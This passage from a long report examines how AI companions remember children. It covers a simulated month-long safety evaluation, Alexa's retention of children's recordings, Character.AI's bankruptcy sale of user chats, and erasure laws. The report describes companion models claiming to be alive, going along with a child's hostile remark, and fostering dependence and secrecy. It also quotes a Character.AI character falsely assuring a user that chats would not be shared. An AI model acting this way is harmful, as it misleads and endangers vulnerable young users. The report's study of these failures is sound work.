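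Each risk has three versions of the user, with high, moderate or low psychological vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user shows distress or seeks out risk openly, while a moderately vulnerable one tends to test the companion's limits indirectly. The researchers ran every combination of model, risk and vulnerability once, for a total of 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day.

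The software has three parts, called Theater, Stage and Judge. Theater writes each day's scene. A model drafts three possible events, and the software picks one, partly based on the simulated user's mood and partly at random. Some scenes come from ordinary life, and others are meant to bring out the risk. Theater also carries memories from day to day. After the last exchange, a model writes a short note of what happened, without guessing at motives. The next day, the system gives the three most relevant notes to both the simulated user and the companion.

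Stage tracks the user's state of mind with numbers between 0 and 1, such as one for separation anxiety. After each day, a model raises or lowers each number by no more than 0.2, depending on how the conversation went, so anxiety takes at least four days to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Another model turns the numbers into an inner monologue, and the model playing the user bases its messages on that monologue.

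Judge, a scoring program built on GPT-4.1, rates the companion's replies each day from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). One risk for ages 3 to 6 is that the child comes to believe the companion is alive. A companion that claims to be in pain gets a 0, one that calls its feelings "a secret" gets a 2, and one that gently explains that it is a robot gets a 3.

When a day scores 0 or 1, Judge searches the earlier days for the reply that led to the problem and takes a point off that day's score. For example, if a companion goes along with a child's hostile remark on day 2, which looks harmless, and this leads to a plainly harmful reply on day 5, day 2 loses a point.

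### Measuring a decline that short tests miss

The average score measures how safe a companion was over the month. To find out whether a short test would have missed a problem, the researchers compared each trial's running average with its first-day score. For each day, they calculated the share of trials whose running average was still at or above the first-day score. They then plotted that share as a curve and measured the area under it, scaled from 0 to 100. A lower number means more trials looked safer on the first day than they turned out to be.

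Here is an invented example with four trials and four days.

| Trial | Daily scores | Running average | At or above its first-day score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Every day |
| B | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 3.3, 3 | Days 1 and 2 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2.5, 2.3, 2.25 | Day 1 only |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Every day |

The share is 100% on day 1, 75% on day 2, and 50% on days 3 and 4. The curve's average height is 87.5 between days 1 and 2, 62.5 between days 2 and 3, and 50 between days 3 and 4. The area is the mean of these three heights, about 67. Trial D is risky throughout, but it counts the same as trial A because it never gets worse. Shen and colleagues therefore warn readers to look at the area and the average score together.

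### Results over 30 days

By day 30, the share of trials at or above their first-day score had fallen to between 37.5% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 55.6% (GPT-4o), depending on the model. After day 20, the overall share fell by only another 1.4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that a test must run for about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, before its estimate of risk stabilizes.

| Age group | Companion product | Model playing the user | Average safety (0 to 4) | Area (lower means more hidden from short tests) |
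|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | "Bobo," a companion for small children | GPT-4o | 2.91 | 55.3 |
| 7 to 13 | "Tutor Book," a study helper | Qwen-Max | 3.17 | 54.5 |
| 14 to 18 | "Sister Lucy," an emotional-support companion | Llama 4 Maverick | 3.17 | 51.3 |
| 19 to 29 | "Mingfei," a very humanlike companion | GPT-4o | 2.64 | 56.1 |

Teenagers had the lowest area, so their risks were the most likely to escape a short test. Crisis handling was the worst case, with only 5 of 18 trials (28%) still at their first-day score by day 30. The researchers explain this by saying that a companion may reassure a teenager well in a single session, but over weeks of sessions teenagers make deeper disclosures and rely on it more at emotional moments.

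It is also worrying that all six models did worse with the moderately vulnerable teenager than with either of the others when the risk concerned intimacy. A model's safeguards seem to be triggered by open distress but not by quiet requests for secrecy or exclusiveness. If that holds for other subjects, Hannah would have got a safer answer at 14 by writing "I have an eating disorder" than by mentioning now and then that she had skipped lunch.

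The area measure has a serious weakness, because a companion whose behavior never changed could produce much the same numbers. Suppose it scores 3 or 4 each day with equal probability. Half of its trials start at 3 and never fall below that. The other half start at 4, drop the first time the companion scores a 3, and can't recover because 4 is the maximum. By day 30, half the trials appear to have declined, and the area is 52.6, which is within the range of the study's four age groups.

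The measure can make a safer companion look worse. If the companion scored 4 on 90% of days and 3 on the rest, the area would fall to 38. This may explain why users with low vulnerability got the safest answers on average but ended the month with the smallest share of trials at their first-day score. But some of the decline is probably real, because DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest average safety of the six models and still had the second-lowest area. A simpler test would compare the average score on day 1 with the average on day 30.

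The differences between age groups are also small. Each group's area is based on 108 trials, and with that many, chance alone would typically move the share on any one day by about five points. The gap between teenagers and young adults is 4.8 points, so a second run might well rank the age groups differently.

The researchers based the 20-day figure on how much further the curve fell by day 30, so their result shows that a 30-day test adds little to a 20-day one, but not what happens on day 300. A running average also responds slowly to late changes. A trial that started at 3, averaged 3.5 for the first twenty days and then dropped to 2 for the last ten would finish with an average of 3 and count as not having declined.

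### Are models least safe just after 18?

Young adults have the lowest average safety in the table, but the study doesn't show that models treat people worst just after they turn 18, when ChatGPT's teen rules end. The study counts 18-year-olds as teenagers, a group with one of the two highest averages, and its young adults are as old as 29. The simulated products also had no teen rules that would end at a set age.

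The two groups differ in more than age. The teenager talks to Sister Lucy, while the young adult talks to Mingfei, which the researchers designed to seem very human. A humanlike companion might encourage dependence at any age. GPT-4o also played the users in the two lowest-scoring groups, while other models played the users in the other two. The researchers chose the model that played each age most convincingly, which is a sensible way to get believable users but makes it impossible to separate the effect of age from that of the model.

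The risks also differ between the two groups. Three of the six risks for young adults scored very low: encouraging independence (1.92), reconnecting the user with other people (2.06) and leaving decisions to the user (2.42). The other three must average about 3.15 to produce the group's overall score of 2.64, which is almost the same as the teenagers' score. So the young adults' low average comes from three risks that the researchers didn't test on teenagers in the same form. Sister Lucy might have done just as badly at encouraging a 16-year-old to make her own decisions.

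The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. Four of the six were least safe with young adults, but GPT-4o was least safe with children aged 7 to 13 and Qwen3 with those aged 3 to 6.

No simulated user grew from one age group into the next. Each trial began with a new person and lasted a month, so no companion had to deal with a 19-year-old whose notes dated from when she was 14. The low scores do suggest that companions are poor at supporting adults' independence, which matters to Hannah at 19 whether or not the problem began when she entered a new age group.

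### How the researchers checked the users and the scores

Shen and colleagues chose the models that played the users by having experts compare candidates for each age group. The experts judged whether the language suited the age, the behavior was plausible, and the model stuck to its assigned character and state of mind. The paper describes no comparison with conversations of real children. Even if experts find a simulated 15-year-old convincing, real 15-year-olds might react differently to the same answers over a month. This problem is probably worst for ages 3 to 6, because most children of that age can't type.

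The researchers chose users to bring out particular risks, not as a representative sample of children. They also point out that it would be unethical to expose real children to companions that might harm them, which is a good reason to start with a simulation.

They checked Judge more thoroughly. Three experts in psychology, education and AI safety scored 100 saved episodes, spread across all five scores, without seeing Judge's ratings. Agreement between Judge and the experts' consensus was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which is good for this kind of scoring. Large disagreements counted more than small ones. Agreement was highest for the clearly safe and clearly unsafe episodes, so there is more doubt about scores in the middle of the scale, where the averages for all four age groups fall.

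The researchers ran no trials without memory, so the study can't show whether the decline came from what the companion remembered, as one might expect from the experiments on sycophancy, or from the user's changing state of mind.

### The longest studies of real children

*The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes what appears to be the longest follow-up of real children with one talking machine. In 2021, 20 families in the Toronto area, each with a child aged 3 to 6, spent 180 days using Luka, a small robot that recognizes picture books and reads them aloud. The researchers interviewed 19 of the families again in 2025, when the children were 7 to 10, and found that 18 still had the robot, although they used it much less after the first year.

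Twelve families described affection for Luka. One 9-year-old cried "He's dead!" when the robot's battery ran out. The children had also changed how they used the robot. An 8-year-old said, "I'm the teacher now," explaining that she taught Luka new stories. According to her mother, the one girl whose family gave the robot away had always seen it more as a tool than as a friend.

The families had all bought a Luka themselves, so they were probably keener on robots than most, and their account of the years in between relies on memory. Luka was also not a chatbot that collects a child's disclosures. But the study suggests that affection for a product can last for years after a child has outgrown it. A family that felt this way about a chatbot might keep an old account open, along with everything stored in it.

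A Dutch experiment is more relevant to the problem of old memories. In *Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024), a robot tutor practiced multiplication with 130 children, mostly 8 to 10 years old, in three sessions within a week. It returned nine months later for a fourth session with 113 of them. With about half the children, the robot used what they had told it before, such as a favorite animal or food, and greeted them with a secret handshake they had invented together. With the others, it used no memory.

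After a break, children rated their relationship with the robot slightly higher if it remembered them. Before the break, both groups rated it 3.8 out of 4. Afterward, the typical rating was still 3.8 with memory but had fallen to 3.6 without it. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the overall effect of memory across both rounds was not significant.

In the first week, children found the math stories more interesting when the robot tailored them to each child's tastes, but nine months later that advantage had gone. About 60% of the tailored stories in the last session drew on information from before the break. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that some of it was out of date, though they add that some children may never have cared much about the answers they gave. They recommend that a robot ask the child after a long break whether what it remembers is still true. One child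 who got the robot without memory saw starting again as a chance to share something more current.

If a 10-year-old's favorite animal can change within nine months, a chatbot should be very cautious about using a note saved four years ago. The evidence is indirect, though. The robot followed written rules and filled in blanks in prepared sentences, so it couldn't draw conclusions about a child the way ChatGPT does. It stored hobbies and tastes, not illnesses, and the children spent only four sessions with it.

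Other studies of children are shorter. A typical one, *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, covers 46 children aged 8 to 10 who had five sessions with a robot over two months. *Learning and Teaching Experiences with a Persuasive Social Robot in Primary School* (Ahtinen and Kaipainen, 2020) describes four months of observing a robot that taught languages, and notes that long field studies with children were still rare. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of users under 18, published between 2022 and 2025, on chatbots built on large language models. It lists longer studies as one of the field's most pressing needs.

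*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. It is therefore hard to tell whether chatbot use causes loneliness or loneliness causes chatbot use.

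*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that among users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but the result depends heavily on that correction. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* describes four surveys of Chinese university students over 18 months, covering their trust in AI and their habits with it.

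These surveys record how people felt and what they did, so they can't show whether a chatbot's answers got better or worse as it learned more about someone. The simulation includes the chatbot's answers, but no real people took part.

### What a test across several life stages would need

A better simulation would follow one invented person as she grows up. She could talk to the same companion for 30 days at each of five ages (9, 13, 16, 18 and 21), with the companion's dated memories of her carried over each time. The same model would play her throughout, and the companion would get the same core questions at every age, plus some specific to that age. Between these months, the researchers would write changes into her life, such as an illness, a recovery or a new liking for math. Because they would know what was true of her at each age, they could count how often the companion relied on outdated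 information.

They would need to run each life more than once both with and without memory, to separate the effect of memory from chance. To test the effect of turning 18, they could change only the age on the account. A hundred such lives would take 15,000 simulated days for each model and memory setting. That is only slightly more than Shen and colleagues simulated in total, so the amount of simulation is no great obstacle.

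Simulated teenagers only do what a model predicts teenagers would do, so someone would also have to study real ones. Following a group of 9-year-olds until they turn 21 would take twelve years. Developmental psychologists often shorten such studies by following several age groups at once. Researchers could recruit participants aged 9, 12, 15 and 18 and cover the whole span by following each group for three years. However, no participant's account would contain memories from nine years earlier, and the company would replace its models several times during the study. With the participants' permission, researchers could save their chat histories and ask each new model the same questions about those histories. They should ask for permission again when a participant turns 18, since a parent may have given it the first time.

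OpenAI could test the effect of turning 18 much sooner. It could recruit users who are about to turn 18, ask ChatGPT a fixed set of questions from a copy of each account a week before the birthday, and repeat them a week after. The user and her history would hardly have changed, so a sudden difference in the answers would almost certainly come from the new rules. The first users to have had ChatGPT's memory since they were 13 will turn 18 in 2029, so there is still time to ask them and their parents for consent.

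## Two companies that kept children's conversations: Amazon and Character.AI

Stored conversations can harm a young user even if no assistant uses them to tailor an answer. A hacker can steal them, employees can listen to them, and the company can train a model on them or sell them. According to the US government, Amazon kept recordings of children talking to its Alexa voice assistant for years after Alexa had answered them. Character.AI kept teenagers' chats with invented characters, went bankrupt in October 2026, and put users' chats up for auction with the rest of the business.

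### What Amazon kept

When someone makes a request to an Alexa device, Amazon saves the recording and creates a transcript. It has offered Alexa products for children under 13 since May 2018. In 2023 the U.S. government sued Amazon, mainly alleging that it kept children's recordings indefinitely by default (U.S. Department of Justice, *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*). COPPA, the children's privacy law, lets companies keep a young child's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for.

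Parents could ask Amazon to delete the recordings, but the FTC said Amazon failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. A parent who had the audio deleted would naturally have thought their child's words were gone. For an assistant with persistent memory, the transcript matters more than the audio, since a language model can search and reuse the text years later.

Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. Responding to a command takes seconds, but improving speech recognition can continue indefinitely. Children speak differently from adults, and the FTC argued that the recordings gave Amazon a valuable database for training Alexa to understand children.

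Amazon denied breaking the law but settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The company said it had designed its children's service to comply with COPPA and had worked with the FTC before adding Alexa to it. It also described the new deletion rule as a small change to its already strong practices. The $25 million penalty equals about 23 minutes of Amazon's sales that year, so the other terms of the settlement matter more.

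A federal court made those terms binding in July 2023. Amazon must delete children's personal information when a parent asks, and it may not use recordings covered by a deletion request to build or improve its products. It must also delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. Tessa Gorman, then the acting US attorney in Seattle, said that some parents might be delighted to keep the recordings for sentimental reasons, but that the choice should be theirs, not Amazon's. Leaving the choice to parents is sensible when the child is 9, but a 17-year-old might reasonably expect to be asked too.

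### Why a rule about inactive profiles misses regular users

The 18-month rule only helps once a child stops using the speaker, because each request makes her profile active again.

Suppose Hannah has a child profile and tells the speaker, just after her ninth birthday, that nobody sat with her at lunch. If she stops using the profile that week, Amazon has to delete it when she is ten and a half, but if she keeps using it, even once a year, the rule never applies and Amazon can keep the remark. The rule therefore does the least for the children who talk to Alexa most, which gives Amazon the most information about them.

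A better rule would start the 18 months from the date of each recording, much as Google does by default with stored Gemini chats.

| Hannah's use of the speaker | If Amazon deletes inactive profiles | If Amazon deletes old recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 9 | The lunch remark goes at 10½ | The lunch remark goes at 10½ |
| Stops at 13 | The lunch remark goes at 14½ | The lunch remark goes at 10½ |
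| Continues past 18 | The lunch remark stays | The lunch remark goes at 10½, and at 18 Amazon holds only what she has said since 16½ |

The order also depends on the child having a profile. If Hannah's parents never set one up and she talks to the kitchen speaker, her recordings are mixed in with theirs, and Amazon has no inactive child profile to delete. Her parents can still ask Amazon to delete her recordings if they know which ones to look for.

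### The 2025 limits on keeping children's data

The FTC has since tightened the retention rule for every company that COPPA covers. The revised rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. It keeps the old requirement that companies retain children's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary, and adds that they may not keep it indefinitely. Each company must also publish a written policy stating why it collects the data, why its business needs to keep it, and when it will delete it.

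In principle this fills the gap left by the Alexa order, because a regular user's recordings now need an end date as well. But the rule sets no maximum retention period, and persistent memory makes the purpose hard to define. A request for a timer has served its purpose when the timer rings, but a saved memory exists to be used later, so a company could argue that it needs the memory for as long as the child has an account. If its policy gave "when the account closes" as the end date, a remark made at 9 might be kept for decades. The FTC could, and probably should, treat such a policy as indefinite retention.

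The limit applies to information that a company collects from children under 13, so it should still protect what Hannah said at 9 after she becomes a teenager.

It is unclear what Alexa does now when a child outgrows her profile. The government's summaries of the order don't mention a child's thirteenth birthday. Amazon could delete the profile, leave it alone until the family stops using it, or convert it into an older user's profile with the history attached. Converting it would be worst for Hannah, because what she said as a small child would become part of a teenager's record without anyone deciding that it should. Parents can avoid this by asking Amazon to delete the recordings before their child turns 13.

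### Character.AI's ban on teenage chat

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters and talk to those made by others, which act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled the case.

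In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day. It also introduced age checks, which are prone to the same kinds of error as ChatGPT's. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

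The ban prevented new conversations but evidently did not remove the old ones. A year later, the company had the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to state attorneys general cited in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The true number of children is probably higher. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2.1 million are accounts with a declared age under 18, and that the states think the company may have filed other children's data as adult data.

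The attorneys general say the material includes sexual exchanges between AI characters and children. In other chats, users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that each chat comes with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. A company could use these scores to protect people, but a dishonest buyer could use them to find vulnerable users.

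Users had reason to think all this would stay private. The company said in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." When a user asked one of its characters whether their conversations might be shared, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission," according to a court filing quoted by Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. A 15-year-old could hardly be expected to know that a chatbot doesn't control what the company does with its data. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats.

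### From bankruptcy to auction in seven weeks

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them they could delete their accounts or download their data. It also warned that it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

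Two days later, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed nine conditions for any buyer of the platform. These included effective age checks and a ban on using chats to train models beyond what users had agreed to. In early November the company published the contract that buyers would sign. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that it contained none of the nine conditions.

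The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the deal would transfer chats to the buyer without users' further consent, and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The states said the buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data.

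Character.AI wanted to keep secret who was backing the bidder, Smirks and Pangs. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Under American bankruptcy law, a court can approve such a sale even if the company's privacy policy barred it from transferring personal information. An independent privacy ombudsman must first join the case and the judge must hold a hearing, and the court can't approve the sale if someone shows that it would break another law. The states have therefore relied on their own privacy and consumer laws. By late November, their coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject the deal or at least exclude children's conversations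 and other sensitive information.

The court case moved quickly, though it affects millions of people. Under the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), objections to the sale were due on November 18, four days after Character.AI named the lead bidder. The ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, joined the case on the same day. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. The company can object that a bankrupt platform loses money and users while it waits, but waiting until March would not make the chats any less sensitive.

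Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, over three times its opening cash offer. The bid works out to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and it also covers the app, brand and AI models. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Neither sale is final, but the court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both around December 31.

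In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data "to a data buyer." It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and that user information will transfer with it so that people can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer.

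Both points have some force. Many users would be upset to lose years of stories, and a new operator needs the old chats to show them to users. Leaving out minors' accounts also gives the states part of what they asked for. But a buyer that runs the platform can change its plans later. If the final contract is as loose as the first one, Smirks and Pangs could resell the data or use it for advertising. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America had already warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the states also fear a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary ban on teenage chat.

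### Sixteen then, eighteen now

Suppose Hannah wrote to a "therapist" character about her recovery when she was 16, and has since turned 18. If "under-18 users" means people who are under 18 when the sale closes, her account goes to Smirks and Pangs with everything she wrote at 16. If it refers to her age when she wrote the chats, those chats aren't transferred. Neither the company's announcement nor the press accounts of the contract make clear which meaning applies.

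The first reading fits the wording better, because an 18-year-old isn't an under-18 user and the company talks about leaving out accounts, not individual chats. The states argue for the second reading. According to the filing that Hong quotes, state law bars the company from selling chats "created when they were minors."

| User | If age at the sale counts | If age at writing counts |
|---|---|---|
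| Is 16 and gave her real birth date | Nothing transfers | Nothing transfers |
| Wrote at 16, is now 18, gave her real birth date | Everything transfers | Only what she wrote as an adult transfers |
| Is 16 and claimed to be an adult | Everything transfers, unless the company has found out her age | Everything transfers, unless the company has found out her age |

The middle row covers many people. Teenagers lost open-ended chat by November 25, 2025, about thirteen months before the sale is due to close, so everyone who was 17 on that day will be 18 by the time it closes. On the first reading, the buyer would get whatever they wrote as minors and haven't deleted, even though the company had decided they were too young for those conversations.

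Under the first reading, any delay, even one meant to protect children, would also give the buyer more accounts full of chats that minors wrote. If the 2.1 million accounts are spread evenly across users aged 13 to 17, about 35,000 of those users turn 18 every month, so each month's delay would add about 35,000 accounts.

The user's age when she wrote a message is a better test than her current age, because the message doesn't become less private when she turns 18. This test should also be easy to apply, since software can pick out everything she wrote before 18 if the company has her birth date and the date of each message. If a child lied about her age but the company's own age checks identified her as a minor, the company should go by those checks.

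Some 18-year-olds would want their old chats to move with them. Before the sale closes, Character.AI could ask each one whether to transfer, download or delete what they wrote as a minor. Many people who used the app at 15 have forgotten they have an account and won't answer. The company should leave their chats out of the sale.

Leaving data out of a sale also doesn't delete it. Character.AI's announcement doesn't cover what happens to the minors' chats that stay with the bankrupt company. If the company closes, somebody will have to destroy those chats, and the court could include that duty and a deadline in the order approving the sale. Meanwhile, Hannah can delete her account herself.

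### What the models may have learned

The AI models are also going to Smirks and Pangs, and even a perfect sorting of the chats would leave them out. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' conversations. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training, and that outsiders can sometimes recover it. The chance of someone extracting one teenager's confession this way is probably small, but deleting her chats wouldn't reduce it.

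In 2022 the FTC required the weight-loss company WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy children's data collected through its Kurbo program, along with any models or algorithms built with it. The states have cited such cases and asked the court to exclude from the sale any models trained on sensitive data. Excluding them would be a severe remedy for Character.AI, because the platform can't run without a model and the buyer might withdraw. A less drastic option would be to retrain from a version that had not used minors' chats. That may be possible, since the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from. Jones wants the court to have those records reviewed.

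The Alexa settlement was milder. It prohibited Amazon from using recordings to improve its products after someone had asked for their deletion. The FTC's summary of the terms doesn't mention destroying models already trained on children's voices. The difference seems defensible, because a speech recognizer trained on children's pronunciation threatens privacy less than a chatbot trained on what they said in confidence.

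### When the data outlast their purpose, or the company

Amazon kept children's recordings after the reason for collecting them had passed. Because the company was still in business, a court could order it to delete profiles, pay a penalty and answer for any further violation. Character.AI made promises about its data, but the data may outlast the company. A large fine would be little use against a bankrupt business, because the money would come out of what is left for its other creditors, who may include people it harmed.

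A fixed expiry date would have helped in both cases. If Character.AI had deleted every minor's chat after 18 months, then on December 31, 2026 it would have only those written between the end of June 2025 and the ban on open-ended chat, which began less than five months later. Everything teenagers had written before then, going back to the app's public opening in 2022, would be gone. By the end of May 2027 the company would have none of these chats left to sell.

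Expiry also protects users better than a promise never to sell their data, which a court may set aside and which may not bind a new owner. But teenagers could lose writing they want to keep, such as a long story made with a favorite character or a record of how they got through a bad year. Character.AI could remind them a month before each deletion and include a link to its existing download tool.

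## Laws that let people erase what they disclosed as children

Even if a company sets no expiry date, Hannah may be able to make it erase what she said at 14, depending on where she lives. A resident of France can demand this at any age. A 2013 California law lets minors remove things they have posted, but only until they turn 18, and it doesn't seem to cover private chats.

### Three laws compared

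The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure on several grounds. One of them, in Article 17(1)(f), concerns data collected from children.

| | GDPR, Article 17(1)(f) | France's data protection act | California's 2013 "eraser" law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The child, or the adult she has become | Anyone who was a minor when the company collected the data | A registered user in California who is still under 18 |
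| For what | Personal data collected in offering an online service directly to a child | Personal data an online service collected while she was a minor | Content she posted that at least one other person can see |
| By when | She can ask at any age; the company has a month, or three in complicated cases | She can ask at any age; after a month without erasure or a reply she can complain, and the regulator has three weeks to decide | She must ask before she turns 18; the company has no fixed deadline |
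| Main exceptions | Free expression, legal duties, public health, research, legal claims | Broadly the same | Legal duties, anonymized content, other people's copies, content she was paid for |

Under Recital 65 of the GDPR, which explains the purpose of Article 17, someone who consented as a child without fully understanding the risks should be able to have the data erased later, "notwithstanding the fact that he or she is no longer a child." The British data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes this passage in *How does the right to erasure apply to children*. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, gives the example of a person who used a blog or social network as a minor, which is similar to Hannah's case with her chatbot account.

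But Article 17(1)(f) refers to another article, on children's consent, so a company that relied on its contract with the user instead of her consent might argue that the childhood ground doesn't apply. The GDPR also doesn't define "child," so it is less clear that the ground covers a 17-year-old than a 10-year-old. Hannah could still use other grounds, for example that the company no longer needs the data.

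French law avoids the second problem because it applies to anyone who was a minor at the time. In 2017, the government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 86835* that the rule was meant to deal with the "digital traces" minors leave on social networks, and that it had deliberately shortened the procedure for them. If Hannah lived in Lyon, asked for erasure on June 1 and got no answer, she could complain to the regulator, the CNIL, on July 1 and should have a decision by July 22.

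The French act also requires joint consent from child and parent when the child is under 15 (2019 edition, annotated by AFCDP, an association of data protection officers). Hannah was 14 when she disclosed her eating disorder. If the company relied on her consent alone, it had no valid consent to use what she wrote, which gives her another ground for erasure.

The National Assembly later adopted Iordanoff's *Amendement n° 7*, which would let the CNIL go to court when a company ignores a minor's erasure request. The text refers to a minor, so it might not help someone who asks at 18 to erase what she wrote at 14.

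### Why California's eraser law misses chats

The California law was written for social media. According to Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016), content counts as "posted" only if someone besides the minor can access it, so a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't qualify. If Hannah had shared a chat through a public link, the law might cover the shared copy, but the company could comply by hiding it from others while keeping it on its servers. An assistant with persistent memory could then still use the chat.

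The law firm InfoLawGroup's *New California Regulation Regarding Minors Is Coming* (2014) interprets the right to erasure as belonging only to people still under 18. A user would therefore lose it at 18, about when she might start worrying about what employers can find.

Hannah would do better under California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents of any age ask large businesses to delete personal information collected from them. That clearly covers her chats, but it is less clear whether it covers a description of her that the company's software wrote.

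### New York requires new consent at 18

The New York Child Data Protection Act, already in force, applies to a wide range of websites, apps and other online services with users under 18, according to Morrison Foerster's *The New York Child Data Protection Act*. The Act may matter more for old memories than the chatbot law, a separate law that takes effect in January.

Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, a company that learns a user is no longer a minor may not process any of her earlier data that the act covers until she gives informed consent. It must also notify her that she may be losing protections. The chatbot law's limit on using old disclosures ends once Hannah turns 18 and passes an age check, but this act could still prevent the company from using them until she consents.

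The act has exceptions for processing that is strictly necessary for certain purposes, and a company could argue that memory is part of the service she asked for. A court would probably have to decide how far the exceptions go. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether it thinks it needs new consent.

Another provision, in New York State Senate's *899 FF*, requires deletion without any request. When a company determines or is told that a user is a minor, it must delete her personal data within 30 days, unless COPPA permits the processing, the processing is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, or the company gets informed consent. If the Hannah who gave a false birth date proved at 15 that she was a minor, OpenAI might have to delete much of what it had collected while it listed her as an adult. A guess by age-prediction software is less certain to start the 30 days.

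### Bills that would stop most memories from forming

Some American lawmakers want to keep companies from building a long-term memory of a child in the first place. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes a bill under which companion chatbots would by default delete a child's conversations within 48 hours, and only a parent could turn on persistent memory.

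This was the bill as of July 1, two months before California enacted its chatbot laws, so it is only a guide to what legislators considered.

Under the 48-hour rule, Hannah's March disclosure and any warning based on it would have been deleted before she asked for a very low-calorie meal plan in April. The bill would also have required the company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. That partly makes up for the deletion, but alerting a parent wouldn't help the model recognize the April request as dangerous. Giving parents sole control over memory is also hard to defend for a 17-year-old who wants her tutor to remember where she is in calculus.

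Senator Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the FTC ban chatbots from using a minor's data from earlier sessions to shape answers. Companies also couldn't build personality profiles of minors. The bill counts inferences as personal data, so a company couldn't get around it by replacing "I have an eating disorder" with its own note that the user is "anxious about food." It allows companies to use minors' data to identify and address risks of harm, an exception that New York's twelve-hour clause lacks. But its limits apply only while the user is a minor, and it doesn't give users a right to have old data erased when they grow up.

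A draft federal bill posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) would fill that gap by requiring chatbot companies to delete the chat log or personal data of a user of any age on request. It would also forbid companies to punish users for asking, for instance by charging them more.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* explains that state laws often define companion chatbots partly by their ability to remember earlier interactions. A company might therefore avoid some of these laws by removing memory. That would solve the problem of old disclosures, but it could also exempt the product from rules about self-harm, which are just as necessary for a chatbot without memory.

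### What a company can actually delete

Suppose Hannah has a valid right to erasure and asks the company to erase everything from before her eighteenth birthday. The company can select the chats by date, so she doesn't have to find each one herself, as she would with ChatGPT's own controls. If she once gave a false birth date, her identity document proves how old she was.

| What the company holds | Does a right to erasure reach it? | Can the company delete it cleanly? |
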